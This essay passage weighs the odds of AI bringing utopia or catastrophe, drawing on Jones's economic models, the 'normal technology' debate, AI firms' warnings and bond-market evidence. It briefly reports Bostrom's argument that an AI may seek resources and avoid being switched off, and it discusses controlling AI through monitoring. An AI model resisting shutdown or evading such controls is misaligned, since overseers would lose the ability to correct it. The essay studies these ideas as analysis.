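Most technologies cause harm only when someone misuses them or makes a mistake. Bostrom argued in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that a very capable AI could also have harmful goals of its own. His orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could, in principle, be combined with almost any final goal. A system might be brilliant at planning and have the sole goal of making paperclips. If the thesis is right, developers can't assume that a more capable system will have better goals, and an AI could do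 great harm even if everyone who used it meant well.

The orthogonality thesis is only about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, though, and developers will not pick a goal at random. To argue that harm is likely and not just possible, Bostrom added that many different goals would give an AI reasons to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Whether real systems will pursue goals that single-mindedly depends on how people train them, which the thesis doesn't cover.

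Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, made a broader argument in *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild* (2021). If people or their machines begin settling the galaxy this century, the present is obviously an extraordinary time. If it takes another 100,000 years, the delay is still less than a thousandth of 1% of the galaxy's age, so people alive today are among the earliest members of an enormous civilisation. Anyone who thinks it will never happen has to expect that something will destroy civilisation or that technology will permanently stop short of what settlement requires, and Karnofsky considers confidence in either a striking view too.

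Karnofsky's argument is a good reply to someone who dismisses a forecast merely because it sounds extreme, but it is much weaker evidence about AI. His three cases would look the same if AI stalled tomorrow and some other invention took people to the stars in the year 50,000, so a person could accept his whole argument and still expect AI to matter about as much as the telephone.

### Jones's model of growth and extinction

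If AI could bring both extremes, the size of the benefit relative to the harm still matters. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) built two small models to compare them. He started with rough calculations after watching AI developers promote the technology while warning about it, according to *What point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research.

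In the simpler model, a society decides how many years to run an advanced AI. Each year raises consumption per person by about 10% and carries a 1% chance of extinction. Jones says his risk figures are "completely made up". US estimates put the value of a year of life at about $250,000, or six times average annual consumption per person. A 1% chance of extinction is therefore as bad as a 6% cut in consumption. This is less than the 10% gain from a year of AI, so the society should start running it.

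As people grow richer, they value life more relative to further consumption. They should stop using the AI when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the 1% yearly risk is then as bad as losing 10% of a year's consumption, which equals the value of the growth. If the yearly risk were 2%, it would be as bad as losing 12% from the beginning, more than the growth is worth, so they should never switch the AI on.

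How long the society should run the AI depends on the curvature of utility, or how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists often measure with a number called γ (gamma). When γ is 1, utility is logarithmic, so every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, and the society should run the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. When γ is 2, it should stop after four and a half years, when it is 57% richer and has taken a total extinction risk of 4%.

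The difference is so large because wellbeing has a ceiling when γ is 2. With today's consumption set at 1, wellbeing in Jones's calibration is 7 − 1/*c*, where *c* is consumption. It is 6 today and can never exceed 7, so infinite wealth would add one unit while extinction would remove six. If the only alternative were living at today's standard forever, people should accept a gamble on infinite wealth only if the chance of extinction were below one in seven, about 14%.

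Jones's second model halves that limit to 7%, because ordinary growth of 2% a year would eventually bring much of the gain without the risk. In this model, society faces the whole risk at the moment it adopts AI, and AI may also reduce the death rate. The table gives the highest chance of extinction worth accepting.

| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
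|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

When γ is 2 or 3, halving the death rate matters far more than infinite wealth. It would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and the limit on how much consumption can add to well-being doesn't apply to longer lives. The effect is even stronger for someone who cares more about future generations. When γ is 2 and consumption becomes infinite, the risk that person should accept falls to 3% if AI leaves the death rate unchanged, but rises to 91% if AI halves it.

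Whether AI "has both extremes" depends partly on whether outcomes are measured by consumption or wellbeing. If a forecaster expects either unlimited riches or extinction, the gap in consumption between the two is enormous, but the riches may raise wellbeing only slightly above today's level. The prospect of curing most diseases does more to offset a risk of extinction than the prospect of wealth.

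Despite a common suspicion, continuing to work on AI is poor evidence that a developer doesn't really believe in a 10% to 25% chance of catastrophe. The table shows that, with γ at 2, someone with Amodei's estimate should refuse the gamble if AI brings only wealth, but could accept it if AI also doubles the length of life. Such a developer might also think that rivals would build AI anyway, which the model doesn't consider. The gamble may still be unwise. Jones leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer, and his model treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Anyone who thinks extinction is worse than that should accept less risk.

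Jones says that AI seems most likely to threaten human existence in the same worlds where it raises living standards most. This is the structural argument, but he assumes it rather than deriving it. Growth and risk are separate numbers in his equations, and he could have set either to zero.

### The case for AI as a normal technology

The fullest case against expecting either extreme is Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, April 2025), which compares AI to electricity and the internet. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they say that they expect this "normal" technology to have profound effects and that only in Silicon Valley could anyone take them for sceptics.

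Their main claim is that AI brings benefits and harms when people put it to use, which takes much longer than building it. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan divides the process into four stages: researchers develop a method, companies turn it into products, early users learn what to do with them, and organisations and laws adapt. Each stage has its own delays. For example, an AI model can pass the bar exam, but a lawyer's daily work is different from answering exam questions.

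Safety concerns add to the delay. The original essay describes a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Failures like this give hospitals good reason to adopt such tools slowly. Narayanan also notes that 40% of American adults were using generative AI in 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. He expects the transformation to take decades.

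These delays mainly reduce the chance of extremely good outcomes. A cure for cancer would still need clinical trials, however quickly an AI came up with it. Narayanan and Kapoor add that more intelligence will improve performance only slightly at some tasks, because chance limits what anyone can do. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

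To guard against the worst outcomes, they rely mostly on control. People can audit AI systems, monitor them, and restrict what each can access, much as companies already protect themselves from hackers and careless staff. To stop fraudulent emails, they would improve inbox filters rather than build an AI that can't write a convincing email. In the guide they say that controlling AI without first giving it human values "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

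The guide says that the economic and safety arguments are largely separate, and that a reader can accept one without the other. Someone who agrees that benefits will come slowly but doubts that control will work should therefore lower their estimate of the chance of utopia but not of catastrophe. Slow adoption would then worsen AI's overall prospects without making it a more ordinary technology.

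The original essay also describes what its authors consider the median outcome, but it gives no probabilities. A forecaster who gives each extreme a 10% chance also has a median between them, so she could agree with the essay about the median outcome and still make a paired claim.

"AI as Normal Technology" comes closest to addressing the extreme outcomes when it calls catastrophe from misaligned AI a "speculative" risk, meaning that its true probability might be zero and that research could show whether it is. It compares this risk to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements settled the question. It contrasts both with nuclear war, where more observation is unlikely to resolve the uncertainty. But 2% was a reasonable estimate until those measurements came in. The possibility that research could settle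 whether a risk is real is a good reason to do the research, but not to treat the risk as zero in the meantime.

### Replies, and how the authors answer them

The AI Futures Project replied in 2025 with *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The group is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly improves itself to superintelligence. The reply argues that the boldest users, rather than the most cautious, set the pace. Hospitals may take years to approve a sepsis tool, but doctors can open ChatGPT on their own, and the reply cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used it for clinical decisions. In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor answer with an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors in 2024 had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. Much of the rest of doctors' AI use was routine work such as transcribing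 notes. The two sides disagree about how fast people are adopting AI now, which helps explain why they also disagree about 2035.

The AI Futures Project has a better point about who needs to adopt AI for it to matter. Its scenario depends mainly on adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces. A few thousand people in those organizations could change the world a great deal before most offices had adopted AI. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first, but argues that this doesn't make AI continuous with earlier technologies.

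The deepest disagreement is over whether AI will start to improve itself. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Derek Thompson (2026) reports that Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark sees a 60% chance of this by 2028. Thompson agrees that the American economy still looked normal in May 2026, with average growth and unemployment below 5%. But he contrasts AI with cars, which "did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses". Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a self-improving AI would still face laws, slow organisations and the need for real-world experiments, which it could not overcome by redesigning itself.

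They concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves self-improvement. If they are wrong, they expect to be wrong "wholesale" rather than slightly. So even a reader who is 75% sure they are right, but would give catastrophe a 20% chance if they are wrong, should give it at least a 5% chance overall.

They clarified their position on deliberate misuse in 2026, when they answered Thompson in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, also for the Knight Institute. They write that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption", so slow adoption offers little protection against misuse. The risk depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well society can absorb an attack and recover.

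Computer security is their main example of successful recovery. When the first worms spread across the internet, attackers had a huge advantage for a time, and 15-year-olds could bring down major websites. Companies responded by paying people to report flaws, testing software automatically and fixing it faster. Programs that find security flaws far faster than any human have been freely available for years, and defenders have used them effectively. Biological attacks are harder to recover from, but an attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and governments can make each harder to get.

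The example supports their view only for harms that leave time to learn. Companies survived the first worms, so they could repair their software afterwards. A single release of Bostrom's imaginary disease would allow no second attempt, so the defences would have to be ready beforehand. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to prepare in advance, and they argue that restricting access to AI would gain only a few months, because freely downloadable models are only that far behind the best ones. But they call governments' record on this kind of preparation "underwhelming", and say that schools, hospitals and power grids are still poorly defended.

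## What AI companies say, what critics answer, and what markets price

The strength of an argument that AI could bring utopia or catastrophe doesn't depend on who makes it. But most people hear the conclusion from someone who sells AI, and have to decide how much to trust them. Dario Amodei is the fullest example, because he has written one long essay on the benefits and another on the dangers.

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei imagines the five to ten years after "powerful AI" arrives. He means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He guesses it would fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into those years. Doctors could then prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious disease, cut cancer cases and deaths by 95% or more, and double the human lifespan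 to about 150 years.

He reaches this conclusion by asking what limits research. He estimates that more than half of the progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR, and thinks that a much larger number of talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast. He doubts that they could work a hundred times as fast, because experiments on cells and animals take time however clever the experimenter is. He is less confident about economic growth in poor countries, and sees no strong reason why AI should favour peace or democracy.

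Amodei's companion essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, appeared in January 2026. He repeats his definition of powerful AI and asks what a national security adviser should fear if 50 million such AI geniuses appeared in one country in about 2027. They might have hostile goals. Terrorists might use them to kill on a huge scale, or a dictator to seize power. Even if they were peaceful, they might put most people out of work, or change the world too fast for anyone to cope. Amodei rejects the view that AI will inevitably seek power, because he thinks its proponents mistake a vague argument for proof. He believes that with decisive action "our odds are good", and that a "hugely better world" lies beyond the dangers. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than its warnings.

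Amodei assumes in both essays that powerful AI is coming fairly soon, so they are not separate pieces of evidence. He bases this mainly on the fact that AI systems have become predictably better as developers added computing power and training. If that trend stops, most of the promised cures and most of the dangers won't happen, and he admits that AI may not advance nearly as fast as he imagines. Both essays are also conditional. The first describes what could happen "if everything goes right", and in the second he says he does not mean to convey "certainty or even likelihood". Quoting them together as a forecast of utopia or catastrophe leaves out his largest uncertainty, which is whether AI will become that capable at all.

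The best-known collective warning is the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a one-sentence call to reduce the risk of extinction that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed in 2023. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also lists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, as signers. Meta's leaders did not sign. The statement contains no probability, date or promise of benefits, and it does not commit signers to stop building anything. Someone who thought the risk was 1% could sign it as readily as someone who thought it was 50%, so the signatures show that many informed people took the danger seriously but reveal little about how large they thought it was.

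### The charge that danger is advertising

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined "criti-hype" in a 2021 essay called *You're Doing It Wrong*. He complained that academics and journalists, his main targets more than companies, accepted the industry's claims of extraordinary change and merely presented the change as harmful. In *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, Belshaw connects the idea to the writer Cory Doctorow's complaint about the "mind-control ray" that Mark Zuckerberg keeps offering to investors. Advertisers would pay a fortune for advertising that controlled people's minds, so a critic who warns that Meta's does is helping Meta sell it.

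A Vice podcast with Vinsel applied this to claims that AI will kill everyone. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna have since developed the criticism furthest. In KQED's *Beyond the AI Hype Machine*, Bender says "doomers" and "boosters" hold the same position "with just a different twist at the end". She says both believe that AI is a coherent thing, that it is imminent and that nobody can stop it.

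Bender and Hanna open *The AI Con* (2025) with a meeting in late 2023, at which Senator Chuck Schumer asked researchers, executives and campaigners for their "p(doom)" and "p(hope)", the probabilities they gave to disaster and to a good future. The answers on doom ranged from 0 to 90%. Bender and Hanna think such numbers come from fantasy and let powerful people pose as heroes while neglecting harm that has already happened. One of their examples is Robert Williams, whom Detroit police arrested in front of his young daughters after a facial recognition system wrongly matched his driving licence to footage of a thief. Eye magazine also quotes them as saying that people worried about humanity's future ought to be campaigning to cut carbon emissions, but that many are instead in a "mad dash" to build models that use ever more energy.

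The charge of hype could be true even if nobody is lying. An investor who hears that a machine might overpower humanity can infer that it could probably also do ordinary office work. Amodei's own warning about inequality could be read this way. He imagines AI and related companies earning about $3 trillion a year and being worth about $30 trillion. He worries that such fortunes could break society, but an investor could see the same forecast as a reason to buy shares.

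Fear of AI can also shape the law. Large companies can afford to comply with complicated safety rules that would ruin a small competitor, and politicians who are thinking about extinction may pay less attention to wrongful arrests. Amodei wants the United States to keep advanced chips from China, which would hold back Anthropic's Chinese rivals as well as the Chinese government. He also argues that if one company didn't build powerful AI, others would build it nearly as fast, which gives his company a reason to continue. If investors prefer founders who think they are building the most important technology in history, the industry will fill with people who sincerely believe they are.

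That last mechanism makes the charge hard to dismiss, but it also limits what the charge can prove. Bender is right that doomers and boosters share a premise, but the premise may still be true. Two forecasters who disagree about whether a hurricane will hit Texas or Florida both assume that a hurricane is coming, and that assumption may well be correct.

### Does the charge fit what people have done?

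In late 2024, the Obsolete Newsletter found that Elon Musk was the only current leader of one of the biggest technology firms who had said outright that AI might end humanity. If talk of extinction sold AI, we would expect to hear more of it from the companies that make the most money from AI. Mark Zuckerberg had called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid, Satya Nadella of Microsoft had said he was not at all worried about the arrival of human-level AI, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had compared AI to a microwave oven. Nvidia makes most of the chips used to train AI, and its market value had grown from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in two years, so a company can evidently sell a great deal of AI without predicting extinction.

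A critic could reply that Microsoft and Nvidia already had customers, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic first had to persuade investors to pay for years of research. If this narrower argument is right, founders will sound the alarm while they are raising their first money and quieten down once their products sell. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, fits this pattern rather well. In June 2015, while he was helping to found the company, he said that AI would most likely end the world, "but in the meantime, there'll be great companies." By November 2023 he was saying he didn't expect extinction, and his 2024 essay on the coming "intelligence age" didn't mention it.

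The journalist who writes the newsletter thinks Altman probably meant what he said in 2015 and softened it later under pressure from investors, lawyers and regulators. We can't tell from Altman's record which account is right. The narrower version doesn't fit Amodei well. He published the hopeful essay first and the frightening one 15 months later, after a year in which he says Anthropic's valuation grew more than sixfold.

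Some of the warnings also came before the companies had products to sell. In February 2015, nearly a year before OpenAI was formally founded, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. He could not have been advertising OpenAI's products, though he might still have been promoting himself.

Private documents are a better test of what AI companies believe, because there are no customers to persuade. Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which he had co-founded, made several old emails public. In May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good if someone other than Google got there first. But Altman was also pitching to a very rich man who was already known to fear AI. A September 2017 email from Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, two of the other founders, is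 more convincing. They told Musk that the control he wanted over the company could let him become a dictator if it succeeded in building human-level AI. They risked offending their most important funder by raising a danger that would have been absurd unless they thought such AI was possible. So they seem to have believed AI could become that powerful, though this doesn't show that they were right.

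People who give up a stake in AI have less reason to exaggerate. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers, and many researchers who never worked for these companies share his concern. In the KQED interview, Hanna gives the lead author of *AI 2027* as an example of a doomer who works at OpenAI. But Daniel Kokotajlo had left OpenAI in 2024, and had refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although he expected his refusal to cost him shares that made up most of his family's wealth. (OpenAI later let him keep them.)

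Leaving can bring rewards too. New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2023) observes that talk of Armageddon kept Musk and the cryptocurrency trader Sam Bankman-Fried in the news as prophets of the future, though it allows that both might have believed it. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after only four months in a junior job, and according to Axios his resignation drew 142 million views on X. Kokotajlo's willingness to lose a fortune is stronger evidence of sincerity than Coxon's departure, though that doesn't make Coxon insincere.

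The warnings have been an odd kind of marketing for AI companies. Axios reported in September 2026 that the companies were "in full panic" about public hostility, and that Coxon's resignation set off demands for regulation from both parties in Congress. Google, OpenAI and Meta all opposed California's Senate Bill 1047, which the Obsolete Newsletter calls the first real attempt at binding safety rules for AI, even though OpenAI and Google's AI laboratory had warned of extinction the year before. A company might oppose the bill because it wanted to look powerful without being regulated, or because its leaders were truly afraid of AI but thought the bill was bad.

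Amodei and Anthropic's other founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and he supports higher taxes that might fall on AI companies in particular. The pledge weakens the idea that he is exaggerating to get rich, although he would still keep a fifth of an enormous fortune, as well as his influence. His public quarrels with government policy seem to have done Anthropic little harm, since he cites its fast-rising valuation in reply to people who advised him to keep quiet.

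### Two models that their makers held back

The most dramatic way for a company to claim that its product is dangerous is to decline to release it. OpenAI did this in February 2019 with GPT-2, a language model trained on 8 million web pages to predict the next word. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), which Amodei helped write, announced that the company would release only a much smaller version for the time being.

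OpenAI listed dangers that were modest by later standards: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive posts and spam. It also listed benefits, including writing assistants, better chatbots and automatic translation. It acknowledged that GPT-2 sometimes wrote about fires burning under water, and that even on popular subjects it gave a reasonable answer only about half the time. The announcement ended by inviting readers excited about language models to apply for a job.

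Critics objected immediately. EFF, a digital rights group, complained that OpenAI had let a few journalists use the full model before independent researchers could, and had published a list of vague risks instead of a proper assessment. One resulting headline was "Brace for the robot apocalypse." EFF also rejected OpenAI's comparison with "responsible disclosure" in computer security, where a researcher keeps a flaw secret until the software's maker has fixed it, because no maker can fix the public's willingness to believe fake news.

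Others were more impressed. *OpenAI's GPT-2* (KDnuggets, 2019) discussed the accusation of hype, but its writer, a former OpenAI intern, recalled searching the output of similar systems in 2016 for a single plausible sentence, and was "pretty shocked" by GPT-2's story about unicorns that spoke English. *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* (The Gradient) argued that fake text had never been so easy to produce, at a time when people relied heavily on social media for the truth.

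OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in stages and the full model nine months later. By then, the company had results from outside partners. People in a Cornell survey rated the credibility of the full model's writing 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the next largest version. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, but OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Its caution could explain only part of this lack of evidence, because five other groups had already reproduced the complete model, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*.

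So the warning overstated the danger of GPT-2 itself, but it was much more accurate about where language models were going. Within four years, writing assistants, chatbots and machine-written spam had reached huge numbers of people. Someone who dismissed the whole announcement as hype and concluded that language models would never matter much made a larger mistake than OpenAI did.

Amodei later left to found Anthropic, which faced a comparable case in April 2026. The company announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview but said it would not release it to the public because it was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave access to selected companies and maintainers of important programs so that they could make repairs first. It said Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws, including one in the operating system OpenBSD that had gone unnoticed for 27 years.

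Sceptics pointed out that limiting access to a model and making it sound dangerous is good publicity, and that outsiders couldn't check most of the flaws because the details had to stay secret until someone fixed them. AISLE, a security company, reported that small, cheap models could recognise several of the publicised flaws when shown the relevant code. This weakened the idea that only Mythos could understand them, though showing a model where to look removes much of the difficulty of searching millions of lines.

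Within weeks, outside organizations reported their own results with Mythos. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said it had fixed 271 flaws that Mythos found. The British government's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos was the first model to complete the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a company's network. It succeeded in three of ten attempts, but the network had no defenders trying to stop it.

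OpenAI and Anthropic had the same commercial reasons to advertise a dangerous product. But OpenAI's 2019 warning was about what people might do with fluent text, which was hard to measure. Anthropic claimed that its model could do a particular job, and Mozilla could count the repairs. Someone who distrusted both companies equally should still have believed more of Anthropic's claim.

### What an interested speaker's word is worth

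A reputation for building dangerous machines can also hurt a company. On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, whose extinction statement Amodei had signed, published a new statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signers accuse Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026) that the organisers also criticised Anthropic's February decision to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. By 24 November they had counted more than 1,000 signatures.

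This reads more naturally as an attempt to harm Anthropic's reputation when the company was about to sell its shares to the public than as an advertisement for AI's power. Someone who believes that AI is dangerous has good reason to ask whether the company selling it can be trusted with it. The signatures are weak evidence about AI's power, however, because a person can think a company hypocritical without believing its warnings. They came from both safety researchers and people who want AI to advance faster, and one signer, the psychologist Steven Pinker, has long dismissed fears that AI will wipe out humanity.

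Amodei wrote in 2024 that he mostly avoided praising AI's benefits because such praise can look like propaganda when it comes from an AI company, and because spending too much time "talking your book", a finance term for promoting what you own, is bad for the soul. Critics then called his warnings propaganda too. Axios concluded that almost anything an AI company says about its product now sounds suspicious.

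Suspicion of AI executives' claims is reasonable, but people often infer too much from it. A man selling a house would probably say the roof was sound even if it leaked, so his assurance tells the buyer almost nothing (the likelihood ratio is close to 1). It doesn't show that the roof leaks, either. The buyer needs to have a look at the roof, and a listener who distrusts AI executives likewise needs evidence beyond their word, such as Mozilla's repairs.

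### Two reasons for high interest rates

Investors also have a stake in AI, but they lose money when they are wrong. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish therefore suggested looking at the real interest rate, the rate lenders earn after inflation. In *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, they argue that this rate should rise if people expect AI to cause either explosive growth or extinction.

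Suppose a woman is deciding whether to spend $100 now or save it for next year. If she expects to be much richer next year, the money will matter less to her then, so she will save it only for a high return. If she thinks she may be dead next year, she will also want a high return, to make up for the chance that she never spends it. When most people think like this, few want to lend and many want to borrow, so interest rates go up.

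In the simplest version of the economists' model,

real interest rate = impatience + yearly extinction risk + growth.

Impatience is how strongly people prefer to enjoy things sooner, even if they will still be alive and just as rich later. Growth is the yearly rise in consumption per person. The formula assumes that every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, as in Jones's model when γ is 1.

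| What people expect | Impatience | Extinction risk | Growth | Real rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% | 0% | 2% | 3% |
| Explosive growth | 1% | 0% | 10% | 11% |
| Serious danger of extinction | 1% | 5% | 2% | 8% |
| A small chance of each | 1% | 0.5% | 2.8% | 4.3% |

In the last row, people give a 10% chance to explosive growth and a 90% chance to ordinary growth, which averages 2.8%, and also fear a 0.5% yearly risk of extinction. Both halves of this paired forecast push interest rates up. That makes interest rates more useful here than share prices, where hope of profits and fear of disaster can cancel out. But a high rate wouldn't show whether people expected explosive growth or extinction.

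Under this formula, interest rates are a much better indicator of whether investors expect rapid growth than of whether they fear extinction. Amodei suggests that AI might produce sustained growth of 10% to 20% a year, and if everyone were sure of it, real rates would be between 11% and 21%. He also puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. Spread evenly over twenty years, that risk is between 0.5% and 1.4% a year, and it would add only about that much to the interest rate even if investors fully shared his fears.

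Bond yields also depend on when investors expect explosive growth to begin. If they expect it in ten years, it should hardly affect the yield on a ten-year bond. A thirty-year bond would cover ten years of 2% growth and twenty years of 10%, an average of 7.3%, so its real yield should be about 8.3%.

Real yields have been far below that level. At the end of 2025, the US government's thirty-year inflation-protected bonds yielded about 2.5%, and even twice that would fall well short. Chow and his colleagues also tested the theory against data and found that long-term real rates do tend to be higher where people expect faster growth. There is also some evidence that people save less when they fear catastrophe. The economist Joel Slemrod found in the 1980s that Americans saved less in years when the Doomsday Clock, which atomic scientists set to reflect their fear of nuclear war, stood closer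 to midnight.

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi examined how US bond yields changed around the release of major AI models in 2023 and 2024. If each release had convinced investors that utopia or extinction was nearer, long-term yields should have risen. On average they fell, and stayed lower for weeks. In their economic model, this means that investors either lowered their expectations of growth or came to think the extreme outcomes less likely. Greater uncertainty about growth did not seem to explain the fall.

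That counts against the idea that investors recognized more of AI's power with each release, but it doesn't show that they thought AI was weak. Prices respond to surprises, so yields could fall after an impressive model if investors had expected an even better one. The sample is also small, and bond markets react to much other news over several weeks.

### Why bond prices may hide what people believe

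Interest rates depend on many things besides hopes and fears about AI, including central banks, government deficits and the savings of ageing populations. Ten-year inflation-protected US bonds yielded more than 4% in early 2000 and less than −1% in the summer of 2021, and nobody attributes that fall to beliefs about extinction. Company borrowing to build data centres can also raise rates, even if AI never proves transformative.

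The formula also treats everyone as one average person. Amodei expects AI to speed up growth, but also to displace perhaps half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years. Workers who believe him might save more in case they lose their jobs, which would push interest rates down. If most of the gains went to a few people who already had more than they could spend, rapid growth might do little to discourage everyone else from saving.

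A more serious objection is that a disaster raises interest rates only if it kills everyone. Suppose that each year brings a 5% chance of a collapse that kills no one but halves everybody's consumption, with 2% growth otherwise. People would want savings for the bad years so much that they would lend at a real rate of about −2%, as long as they trusted the bonds to keep paying. In the same model, a 5% yearly chance of extinction instead gives a rate of 8%. If investors feared both kinds of catastrophe, interest rates might therefore look ordinary. So low yields can't rule out that investors expect something terrible, though they are hard to reconcile with a confident expectation of explosive growth.

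People who disagree with the market also need a way to bet against it. Someone who expects explosive growth can bet against long-term bonds. If the yield on a thirty-year real bond that pays everything at the end rose from 2.5% to 5.5%, its price would fall by 58%, and anyone who had bet against it would make a large profit. But the bet could lose money for years before other investors changed their minds, and few funds can wait that long. Someone who expects extinction has no similar bet, because nobody would be alive to collect the winnings. The best option is to borrow heavily and spend the money now, but lenders are unlikely to offer thirty-year loans for that.

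Finally, investors may be wrong about AI, as they were about Nvidia, whose shares should have been the easiest to price correctly. Anyone could buy them at the end of 2022, after ChatGPT's release, and the company became eight times as valuable over the next two years.

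## Experiments on how people judge risk and benefit

Even experts with nothing to sell might make paired claims about a technology that turns out to be weak, if people tend to exaggerate both the good and the harm that a new technology will do. Psychologists know of several habits of mind that could have this effect, but another, which they have tested on real technologies, should make paired claims rarer.

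### Why people seldom call one thing both useful and dangerous

Psychologists call a feeling that something is good or bad "affect". According to the affect heuristic, people judge a technology's risks and benefits partly by how they feel about it, because that is easier than weighing the evidence. Someone who likes nuclear power would therefore tend to think it useful and safe, while someone who dislikes it would tend to think it useless and dangerous. Neither would be likely to call it both very useful and very dangerous.

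Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, tested this idea on 54 first-year psychology students in Western Australia. The students rated the risk and benefit to Australian society of 23 activities and technologies, such as cars, pesticides and nuclear power plants. One group of 28 had 5.2 seconds for each rating, after which the computer beeped until they answered. The other 26 took as long as they liked. Hurrying leaves less time to reason, so if feelings connect the two ratings, it should strengthen the connection.

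For each item, the researchers calculated the correlation between the students' risk and benefit ratings. A correlation of −1 would mean that students who rated the item riskier always rated it less beneficial, and 0 would mean no such tendency. The average over the 23 items was −0.37 under time pressure and −0.12 without it. The correlation for alcohol changed the most, from 0.07 among the unhurried students to −0.71 among the hurried ones. For nuclear power, it went from −0.07 to −0.30.

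Time pressure mattered less when the researchers calculated the correlation between perceived risk and perceived benefit separately for each student. The average correlation was −0.45 for hurried students and −0.33 for the others, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. But 49 of the 54 students had a negative correlation, meaning that they tended to see riskier things as less beneficial.

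The students who took their time are probably the better comparison for AI researchers, who have had years to think. Among those students, the ones who thought an item was riskier than others did were not much more or less likely to think it was more beneficial.

Another experiment tested whether changing people's judgement of risk would change their judgement of benefit, and vice versa. About 210 students at the University of Oregon rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives, read a short text about each, and rated them again. Each student's texts dealt with only risk or only benefit. Some students read that the government monitors nuclear plants closely and that the accident at Three Mile Island harmed nobody's health. They lowered their average rating of nuclear power's risk from 7.48 to 6.61 out of 10 and raised their rating of its benefits from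 5.25 to 6.02, although the text hadn't mentioned any benefits.

Individual students' ratings were much less consistent than the averages. The texts changed the intended rating in only half of the 657 cases. In that half, the other rating moved as the theory predicts 45% of the time, stayed the same 31% and moved the opposite way 23%.

### Are useful things more dangerous?

Finucane and colleagues argue that the students' judgments reverse the real relationship between risk and benefit. Very useful activities may be dangerous or safe, but useless ones are seldom very dangerous, because society would ban any that were. Across the things people actually do, risk and benefit should therefore tend to rise together.

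Suppose there are 100 technologies, and that half are useful and half are dangerous, with no connection between the two. Twenty-five will be both dangerous and useless. If governments ban those, all 25 remaining dangerous technologies will be useful, compared with 25 of the 50 safe ones. The bans alone will have created a correlation of +0.5 between risk and benefit.

The argument is plausible, though cigarettes are an exception. But it applies to technologies that society has already had time to accept or reject, and AI is too new for that. So this correlation is no reason to think that AI must be dangerous if it is useful, or vice versa.

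### What happened when others repeated the experiment

Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the Oregon experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain, using the same three technologies and the same texts. The table shows the average change, on a ten-point scale, in people's rating of whichever the text did not discuss, risk or benefit.

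| What the text argued | Rating it left out | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Risk is high | Benefit | −1.01 |
| Risk is low | Benefit | +0.74 |
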